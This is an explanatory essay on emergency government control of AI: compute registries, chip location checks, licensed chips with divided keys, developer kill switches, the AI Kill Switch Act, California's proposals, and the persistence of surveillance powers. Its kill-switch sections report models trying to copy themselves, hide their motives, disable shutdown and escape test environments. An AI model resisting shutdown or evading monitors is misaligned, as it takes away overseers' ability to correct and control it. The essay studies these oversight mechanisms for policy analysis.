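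### How one laboratory could come out ahead

When a government takes emergency control over AI companies, one of them could gain from it. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the president responds to a scare that began at OpenBrain by using the Defense Production Act to move computing power to the company from its American rivals. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Officials want to stay ahead of China while OpenBrain works on safety.

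A crisis could also remove competition from open models. In a CFG scenario called "Big AI", fake videos of the president and his allies turn the White House against openly published models, and executives of the leading laboratories privately encourage this. In one ending, cloud companies are barred from hosting large training runs for such models, and five American companies end up dominating the market. In another scenario, a group of researchers breaks the safeguards on an open model, uncensored versions spread online, and criminals use them for a wave of hacking. Small businesses then have to buy protection from closed laboratories. A company could ask for the same rule out of honest concern for security or to get rid of competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

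A third route is to become the government's sole supplier. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it signed a contract with OpenAI that Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls substantially similar to the one Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI gained work that Anthropic had lost, but the wider market hardly reacted. One market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock-market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. OpenAI also faced official pressure and had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 a few months later.

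The government has good reason to avoid relying on a single supplier. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic partly because it feared the company could refuse a task during a war, and a refusal would be far more effective if the company had no competitors. A sole supplier would in turn depend on the government for chips, electricity and permission to sell abroad. The more likely result is a partnership in which each side can hurt the other, which would still leave a good deal of power with a few executives and officials.

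Company leaders have their own reasons for talking about nationalisation. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Alex Karp of Palantir told a technology summit that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military would be nationalised, Futurism reports. Palantir sells to the military, so the warning also advertised Karp's own approach. Public anger over jobs was the trigger he had in mind, and it could build without an AI accident or attack. Altman thought a government project was unlikely. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, suggested that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon could relieve the pressure on the whole industry. If Newton is right, laboratories may stay independent in a crisis by giving the government much of what it would otherwise take.

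## Shutdown mechanisms and compute registries as means of control

Whoever took charge in a crisis would need a way to get orders carried out in data centres that other people own. The American government now mostly sends such orders by letter or telephone and relies on the company's engineers to act on them. There are more direct methods. A compute registry is an official record of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are. Location checks test whether a chip is still at its recorded location. Licensed chips stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. Developers can also suspend their own models, and lawmakers want to make that ability a legal requirement.

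### Knowing where the chips are

Under a compute registry, the manufacturer reports each chip's serial number and buyer, and later owners report when they sell or move the chip. An official who wanted to halt a large training run could then look up which buildings hold enough chips for it and who runs them, rather than having to find the buildings first.

Owners may not report every move, so regulators also want a way to check. One method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If v is that speed and t is the time for the round trip, the chip can be no further away than:

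d = v × t / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the maximum distance d is 200,000 × 0.01 / 2, or 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by finding a faster route. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit only to 1,500 km.

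How much this proves depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The same reply time to a server in Seoul doesn't rule out Beijing, which is within 1,000 km. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has software that does something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence program, which customers install on their servers, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location partly from network delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre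 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. A single very large data centre can hold more than that.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the program. It gave no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which adds that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company, for example, can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any hardware. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November.

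With its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden country but could not turn it off, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

### Chips that need permission to run

A licensed chip would add the off switch. The design relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. It would work like this:

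1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and stores the licensing body's public key in a protected part of the hardware.
2. The licensing body uses its secret key to sign a short message containing the chip's number and an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until that date.
4. If no valid renewal arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

The licensing body can refuse licences to one chip, one company or everyone, without knowing where the chips are or sending anyone to them. But a refusal takes effect only when the current licence expires. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly through the month, refusing everyone would stop a third of the chips within 10 days and all of them within 30. One-day licences would make refusals take effect much faster, but a fault lasting a day at the licensing body would then stop every chip.

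No American law requires chips to have a remote off switch, and Nvidia says its GPUs have none, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill for the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect.

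Such a law probably couldn't be enforced on chips already in use, because their hardware lacks the protected part. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, half of all compute would still run without one after one year, and an eighth after three. Licensing introduced during a crisis would therefore do little to end it, but a government that had introduced licensing some years earlier could stop most of the world's AI.

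The system has other weaknesses. Chip owners would have years to look for a way around the protection. Anyone who stole the secret key could license any chip, and if the key were lost, all the chips would eventually stop working.

### Dividing the key

One answer to theft and abuse is to divide the secret key among several holders, so that a signature needs a minimum number of them. Suppose there are five holders and any three must approve each renewal. No single holder can renew a licence alone, and nor can two. Three refusals leave only two approvals, so the chips stop. In general, if k of n holders must approve, the number of refusals that stops the chips is:

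b = n − k + 1

Requiring more approvals for renewal therefore lets fewer refusals stop the chips. If four of the five had to approve, two refusals would be enough, and if all five had to approve, one would.

The choice of default matters when the holders disagree or cannot be reached. Suppose investigators suspect a runaway AI system in several data centres. Two of the five holders want to stop the chips, two want to keep them running, and nobody can reach the fifth. The chips will stop if they need three approvals to continue, but will keep running if three holders must sign a stop order.

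Stopping by default is safer if an AI system escapes control, because the system cannot keep its chips running by blocking messages. It also makes data centres less worth seizing. If a government captured one, the licensed chips inside would stop working within weeks unless three holders helped it.

The drawback is that hospitals and banks would lose their AI systems whenever too many holders failed to respond. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of missing a renewal, at least three of the five would miss the same one about 0.9% of the time. With monthly renewals, the chance of at least one accidental stoppage in a year would be about 10%. Letting the systems run by default would avoid this, but a dangerous model could keep running while the holders argued, and whoever controlled the building could block a stop order.

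Dividing the key among several holders also protects people only if the holders are independent. Five agencies under the same president might all follow that president's orders. Any three holders who agreed could renew the licences of their own countries' chips and refuse everyone else's, which would give them the power to stop AI and a near-monopoly on using it.

### Suspending a model from inside the company

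A developer that runs its model on its own or rented servers can stop the programs, cancel customers' access or close particular accounts. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June, and OpenAI quarantined a model's weights after the attack on Hugging Face. This is the only one of the mechanisms that has stopped a frontier model.

A shutdown switch does not work on copies that the developer doesn't host, such as published or stolen weights. A capable model might also resist shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. A dependable switch would therefore have to be out of the model's reach and tested before an emergency.

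### What the holder gains

| Mechanism | What it lets the holder do | What still depends on others | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | Send orders or inspectors to the right place | Owners must obey | Congress is considering an optional record of exported chips |
| Location check | Notice that a chip has moved | Somebody must recover the chip or punish the owner | Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 GPUs |
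| Chip licence | Stop every chip that needs renewal | Manufacturers must build it in | A design, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| Developer's own suspension | Stop a model the developer hosts | Copies elsewhere keep running | In use, with no federal duty to maintain it |

These tools don't supply model weights or people who know how to run them, but officials can threaten to refuse licences to those who have both. For example, an official could refuse to renew a laboratory's chip licences until it agreed to run its model for a surveillance agency. The laboratory would earn nothing while its chips were idle, and switching suppliers wouldn't help if every new chip needed the same licence.

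When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it mainly lost military work. Being denied a licence would threaten all its products and research at once. Its leaders might still refuse, but they would be risking the whole company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would issue shutdown orders through the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their consent. The developer would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

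The secretary must first find that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
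- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Under this test, the secretary could issue an order only after an incident had happened, not just because a disaster seemed likely. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The test is looser about harm, since only the second kind of incident requires any damage. Models fairly often do things their developers didn't intend, so an official who wanted grounds for an order might easily find them.

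The order must be proportionate and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors could then check. A company that defied an order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, far more than a fine under the Defense Production Act.

The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not require the secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, though that court was slow to rule on Anthropic's designation. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill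 sets no specific deadline for doing so.

At first the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. But the secretary, who gives the orders, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, and could use those updates to make more companies subject to the orders.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to outsiders, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they attacked another company's servers, but a court might disagree.

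Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and in late November it was still in committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which someone would have to introduce it again. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, sees signs that kill switches might win enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip controls (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

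### California's recommendations

California's plan has a similar purpose but more limits. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, and in September 2026 he asked state agencies for proposals, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released their recommendations on 18 November.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the proposal would let state officials order a halt before any harm occurred if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. The state's emergency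 office would have to investigate afterwards.

The developer would still respond first. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that California's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent testers would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Models already on independent outside servers would still be hard to stop, according to the recommendations.

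California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. The federal bill allows 15 days. Under another recommendation, the state could cap the development and use of AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would go further than a kill switch because it would give the state a continuing say in research even when there was no emergency.

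The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. It aims to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China, and it covers only chips that leave the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered to the annual defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted, such as an inspection, a statement from a trusted company or a timed signal.

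The department could also keep a partial compute registry by recording each exported chip's location and current user, and requiring manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the details. The registry would be cheap to run, since the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the whole law would need about ten more full-time staff and $12 million up to 2031.

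The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct the department to apply these rules to chips inside the United States. But it doesn't clearly forbid a future secretary from going further. Within two years the department must study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and it may then require them on exports. A chip licence might count as one of these mechanisms.

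In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that these stronger measures might not arrive for about four years and that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to hide things. She wants surprise inspections and a mandatory chip registry.

A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose agreement the bill needed let it into the final defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

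### Safety and seizure

The case for shutdown powers rests largely on the July attack. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that systems that can break out of their test environments need mandatory standards. But a legal shutdown power would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI stopped its agents without an order once it noticed them. It would matter more if a developer didn't believe in the danger or stood to lose too much by stopping.

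Adam Thierer told Reason that a government order was very unlikely to resolve a cyber intrusion quickly and was far more likely to be misused. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). His first objection is fair for an attack that lasts two days but weaker for a model that remains dangerous for months.

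Outside emergencies, governments that distrust each other could also use registries and location checks to verify that neither was secretly training a forbidden model. Any international monopoly on frontier AI would depend on these tools. In a guest post for Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommend faster work on verification technology and warn against creating a regulator that someone could use to concentrate power in a few companies.

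Verification requires information about chips but not an off switch, which a rival government would probably resist. China is unlikely to depend on chips that Washington could shut off. Sharing the key between the two countries would not solve this. If both had to approve each renewal of a chip's permission to run, either could stop the other's chips. If one approval was enough, each could keep its own chips running whatever the other wanted. Adding other key holders would help only if both countries trusted some of them.

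A government planning a takeover would find the same information useful. A full registry would show it which buildings to occupy first, though it would still have to send people and deal with the owners. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official would still need the company's engineers to shut down the model. They could refuse an order they thought unlawful, though this could cost their employer up to $20 million a day. Licensed chips carry the greatest risk of a takeover because they remove both obstacles. A president who controlled the key could stop a rival laboratory without finding its data centre or persuading anyone who worked there.

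## Whether emergency measures outlast the emergency

A president who took control of chip licences after an attack might have to give up that control when the danger passed. Leicht expects governments to return only part of what they take in a crisis. The economist Robert Higgs made a similar claim about the whole American government in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Past emergencies provide a good deal of evidence for his claim, though more for some kinds of power than for others.

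### The ratchet effect

In Higgs's account, government grows slowly in normal times, expands suddenly when a crisis begins and stays large while the crisis lasts. Afterwards it shrinks, but not to its earlier size, and then resumes its slow growth from a higher starting point. This is called the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

The size of government after a crisis should be compared with what it would have been without the crisis, because most governments were growing anyway. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors and normally adds 2% a year. A crisis doubles its staff to 200, and four years later it has fallen to 130. Without the crisis it would have had about 108, so the ratchet, meaning the increase left by the crisis, is 22 inspectors. If the agency then stayed at 130, ordinary growth would have reached the same number about thirteen years after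 the crisis began, and the crisis would have made no lasting difference. Higgs claims that the gap doesn't close this way.

Higgs cared more about the scope of government than its size. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages gets bigger, but one that conscripts them gains a new power over people. He thought governments in a crisis prefer commands partly because commands hide the cost. Taxpayers see a conscript's small pay in the budget but not the wages he gave up. An order that put the government first in the queue for AI chips would hide its cost similarly.

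Scholars have proposed several reasons why governments only partly roll back emergency measures. A crisis creates agencies, whose staff know their programmes better than anyone else and can argue that they are still needed. It also creates beneficiaries, such as contractors and protected firms, that would each lose more from repeal than an ordinary taxpayer would gain.

Precedents last even when the agencies close. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and President Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime to close the country's banks in 1933. Higgs put most weight on changed expectations, arguing that people who have lived under controls without seeing the disasters opponents predicted accept the next set more easily. In a later summary for Econlib, an economics website, he gives the example of Americans who opposed big government in 1930 but favoured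 it after fifteen years of depression and war.

Figures in the same summary show that crises can't fully explain the growth of government. American government spending rose from 7.5% of national output in 1913 to 27% in 1960. But Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, went from 10.4% to 31% over the same years and reached 64.1% in 1996, more than any other country listed. Japan lost the Second World War, and its government spent a smaller share in 1960 than in 1937. Higgs accepts that changing ideas and the growth of industry and cities also enlarged governments, and he warns that spending is a poor measure of power. Emergency control of AI might cost very little, so the histories of particular government powers are a better guide than national budgets.

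### Section 215 and the telephone records

The surveillance laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 are the closest precedent, because they also gave security agencies access to systems that private companies ran. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. Before then, the FBI could use secret court orders in foreign-intelligence cases to get records from only a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car-hire firms. Section 215 of the act extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone. Congress was uneasy enough to make the section expire at the end of 2005.

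Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act several times instead of letting it expire. In March 2006 it added a requirement, meant to restrain the FBI, that the records be relevant to an authorised investigation. Since October 2001 the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls, which show who called whom, when and for how long, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to approve this collection under Section 215. It argued that some of the records were bound to be relevant to terrorism and that analysts could find those only by searching the rest, so all of them were relevant. The court agreed, and the relevance requirement became the legal basis for collecting the records of most calls in the country.

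The court did not write a full explanation of this reading until August 2013. Congress renewed Section 215 twice in 2011, the second time until June 2015. The Justice Department had prepared a classified description of the programme for members to read, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House that year. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling them what the interpretation was.

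In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped against more than fifty terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members have clearances, then examined the telephone programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the collection.

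A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015. Section 215 lapsed briefly at the start of June before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular suspect. Even this narrower system collected about 534 million records in 2017 from 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had collected this way because the companies had sent some it had no right to receive, and in early 2019 it stopped using the system. The oversight board later found that the system had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

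Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, after more than eighteen years, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal. The FBI went back to the narrower power it had before 2001, except in investigations that had already begun. The NSA had abandoned the best-known use of Section 215 a year before the lapse.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar origin. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) traces it to another programme from the Bush years, under which the NSA intercepted messages without warrants. Newspapers exposed that programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress wrote much of it into law. Under Section 702, agencies target foreigners outside the United States, and American phone and internet companies must hand over the targets' messages. The surveillance court approves the general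 rules once a year but not the individual targets.

The programme also collects messages that Americans send to its targets, and officials can later search for those messages without a warrant. AP reports that FBI analysts made improper searches about the January 2021 Capitol riot, the 2020 racial justice protests and political figures. These abuses turned some Republicans as well as Democrats against the programme, but Congress renewed it in 2024, as it had in 2012 and 2018.

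The last renewal of Section 702 ran out in April 2026, and Congress passed short extensions while it argued about whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Trump then named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national-security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and most Democrats refused to support any extension while he was in line for the job. The House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the same day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5.

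Surveillance continued after the US spying law expired because Congress had included a provision that lets collection continue until the court's current approval expires, as Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The court had last approved the programme in March, so the agencies had nine more months. Companies still have to comply, and the fine for refusing is $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

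Section 702 of FISA was still lapsed in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA had asked Congress in November to restore it, and by the 18th nobody had decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who now heads the intelligence community, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

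The expiry date gave Congress some leverage. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned officials to seek a renewal before January because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". But Congress has to pass a law to make those changes, and the agencies can keep working under the old rules until March.

### Why the telephone programme ended first

The telephone programme lasted as long as it did because it was secret. Nobody outside a small circle could challenge an interpretation they had never seen, and the programme had lost its legal basis within two years of the leak. But Section 702 survived, even though Snowden revealed a good deal about it too. The details are still secret. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the court's March 2026 ruling objected to search tools that let analysts find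 Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. The court renewed the programme anyway. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed in September, and members of Congress were still debating the renewal without a public version.

The bigger difference was whether each programme was useful, and whether anyone independent could find out. The telephone programme had few claimed successes, and the oversight board could examine each one. Later in 2014 the board examined Section 702 and judged that programme valuable. Officials now say that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702, and credit it with helping to find the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri. The 60% figure shows how much the agencies use the programme, but not how much they could have learned without it. An outsider would need access to secret files to estimate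 that. The board had such access, but in January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

The NSA gave up its telephone programme when the results no longer justified the trouble, even though it had already built a system to store and search billions of records. Section 702 would be harder to close because several agencies have planned their work around its output for almost two decades. Closing it would mean retraining analysts, finding other sources and explaining any attack that followed.

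Both programmes depended on private companies, which proved to be a weakness for the first. After 2015, errors by the phone companies left the NSA with records it could not lawfully keep. Section 702 compels companies to cooperate and protects them from lawsuits, which has so far kept them in the programme. In June, *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus 2026) reported that carriers were warning they could not be expected to bear the legal risk once the law expired. Clayton made the same point in November, citing possible refusals by internet companies as a reason to renew the law soon. A company that refused could cause delays, though KIOS quotes a privacy lawyer who expects the surveillance court to order compliance quickly.

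Two cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but they suggest that a secret measure can last a long time without being useful, and that a useful one can continue after it becomes public.

### Measures that governments gave back

In December 1917, with freight cars stuck at the eastern ports, President Wilson took over the country's railways. A new federal administration ran them as one system, raised wages and increased freight rates by about a quarter. It paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits and lost more than a billion dollars. In March 1918, Congress promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The official in charge later asked for five more years of control, and the unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railways on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control.

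The railway companies still existed, with managers ready to take over, shareholders who wanted their property back and a legal deadline for its return. Ending federal control was also popular because shippers blamed the government for high rates. The law that returned the railways nevertheless gave an existing regulator new powers to set minimum rates and approve new lines and share issues. Higgs would call that a ratchet, although the government could no longer operate the railways itself.

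The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, gave the American government sole ownership of material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly every plant that could make it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret automatically, whoever discovered it. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, American companies wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to sell peaceful reactors abroad. That year Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The government loosened its control over commercial uses, from which others stood to profit, but kept its monopoly on weapons, which it valued for its own power. The secrecy rules still apply.

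Courts and voters cut back some pandemic powers much faster. Michigan's legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's state of emergency beyond April 2020, so she continued it under the state's 1945 emergency law. The state's supreme court struck down that law in October by four votes to three. Whitmer lost her open-ended power to issue orders, but much of what she had ordered stayed in force because the state health department reissued rules on masks and gatherings within days under a separate public-health law.

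Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's state of emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court ruled that he could veto the measure. In May 2021, voters changed the constitution so that the legislature could end an emergency without the governor's consent. The Cato Institute notes that Kentucky and Ohio also limited their governors' emergency powers, and that such reforms came only after governors had used those powers.

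The emergency measures that governments ended were mostly visible ones that annoyed people who could push for repeal. Shippers knew what they paid for freight and restaurant owners knew their dining rooms were closed, but people whose telephone records were in an NSA database didn't notice. People seldom organise to repeal a measure when they can't see how it harms them, so Higgs's point about hidden costs applies after a crisis as well as during one.

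### Emergencies and democratic decline

Case histories can be chosen to suit an argument, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many countries. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode, meaning to lose some of its democratic qualities, under a state of emergency. If a country's normal chance of eroding in a given year were 4%, its chance during an emergency would be 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

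Their result also depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries over the same years. They acknowledge that a state of emergency may make democratic decline worse, but can also be a symptom of decline that had already begun.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Take 100 weak democracies that each have a 10% chance of eroding and 100 strong ones with a 2% chance, and assume that emergencies do no harm at all. If 60 of the weak ones and 20 of the strong ones declare an emergency, the expected rates are:

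with an emergency: (60 × 10% + 20 × 2%) / 80 = 8%
without one: (40 × 10% + 80 × 2%) / 120 ≈ 4.7%

Democracies under an emergency could be about 71% more likely to erode even if the emergencies caused none of the erosion. Researchers can adjust for weaknesses they can measure, but a government already planning to evade its courts may look much like any other until it acts.

There is good evidence that newer and less robust democracies are more likely than strong democracies or dictatorships to declare emergencies. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, which compared 180 countries in the first half of 2020, 101 of which declared an emergency. Strong democracies had more to lose politically, and dictatorships already had the powers they wanted. The number of deaths made no significant difference, and 50 countries declared an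 emergency before anyone there had died of the virus. Countries were also more likely to declare one if others in their region had. So after an AI attack on one country, its neighbours might adopt emergency measures without being attacked themselves.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt analysed 850 emergencies in their book *State of Emergency* and found that a fair share of countries quickly returned to their earlier levels of civil liberty and institutional quality. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power in an emergency, and some countries might never recover fully. This supports the earlier suggestion that the laws in place before a crisis affect what remains afterwards.

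Governments can break the law in an emergency even where institutions are strong. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. This may be because governments with fewer legal limits have fewer opportunities to violate them. Courts that catch violations, as Michigan's did, also offer more protection than laws that permit everything.

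Comparisons between countries provide little evidence about the United States in particular. Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Lührmann and Rooney, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, argued that American democracy was far more robust than Turkey's but that the declaration still carried real risks. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Biden ended it on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared another on his first day back in 2025. Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has lasted through every presidency since. A president can renew an emergency each year with a signature, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

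An attack may do lasting damage mainly through routes other than a formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* compares emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics hostile to opposition, and tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to undermine democracy through the last two. Studies that count declared emergencies would also miss all of the American government's 2026 measures against AI companies.

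### Which AI measures would be likely to last

The June licence requirement for Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, was more like the takeover of the railways than the telephone programme, because customers noticed it at once and researchers could explain its harms in public. A ban on large training runs, or a rule that sent most of a cloud company's chips to the government, would also have angry opponents from the start. Either measure could last if the public was frightened enough, but opponents would keep calling for its repeal.

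Early access to models is more like the surveillance programmes, because the NSA's test is classified and a delayed release takes away nothing customers already had. If an official told Congress that early access had prevented an attack on the power grid, an outsider checking the claim would need to know which flaw the model had found, whether the developer would have found it anyway, and whether anyone was about to exploit it. Most of that would be secret. Britain's AI Security Institute can publish its own estimate of what a model can do, but not how much the NSA gains from having the model first.

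Agencies would also come to rely on the models. An analyst who uses an unreleased model to search intercepted messages will plan work around it, and the agency may stop hiring people to search by hand. Newer models could then expand what agencies can do under existing legal powers. Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups made this argument in November, warning that AI was making it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale.

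The arrangement still has less legal force than Section 702, because developers don't face fines of $250,000 a day for declining to take part. Officials would also soon have an outdated model if a developer stopped cooperating.

The history of Section 702 suggests how this could change. The Bush administration's secret programme was legally vulnerable when newspapers exposed it in 2005. Congress responded by making most of it lawful and giving the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, which made the programme much harder to end. Congress could do the same with early access if a leak revealed that the government's access went further than the published order allows. The new law might include useful limits, but it would also require companies to provide access that they now give voluntarily and can withdraw.

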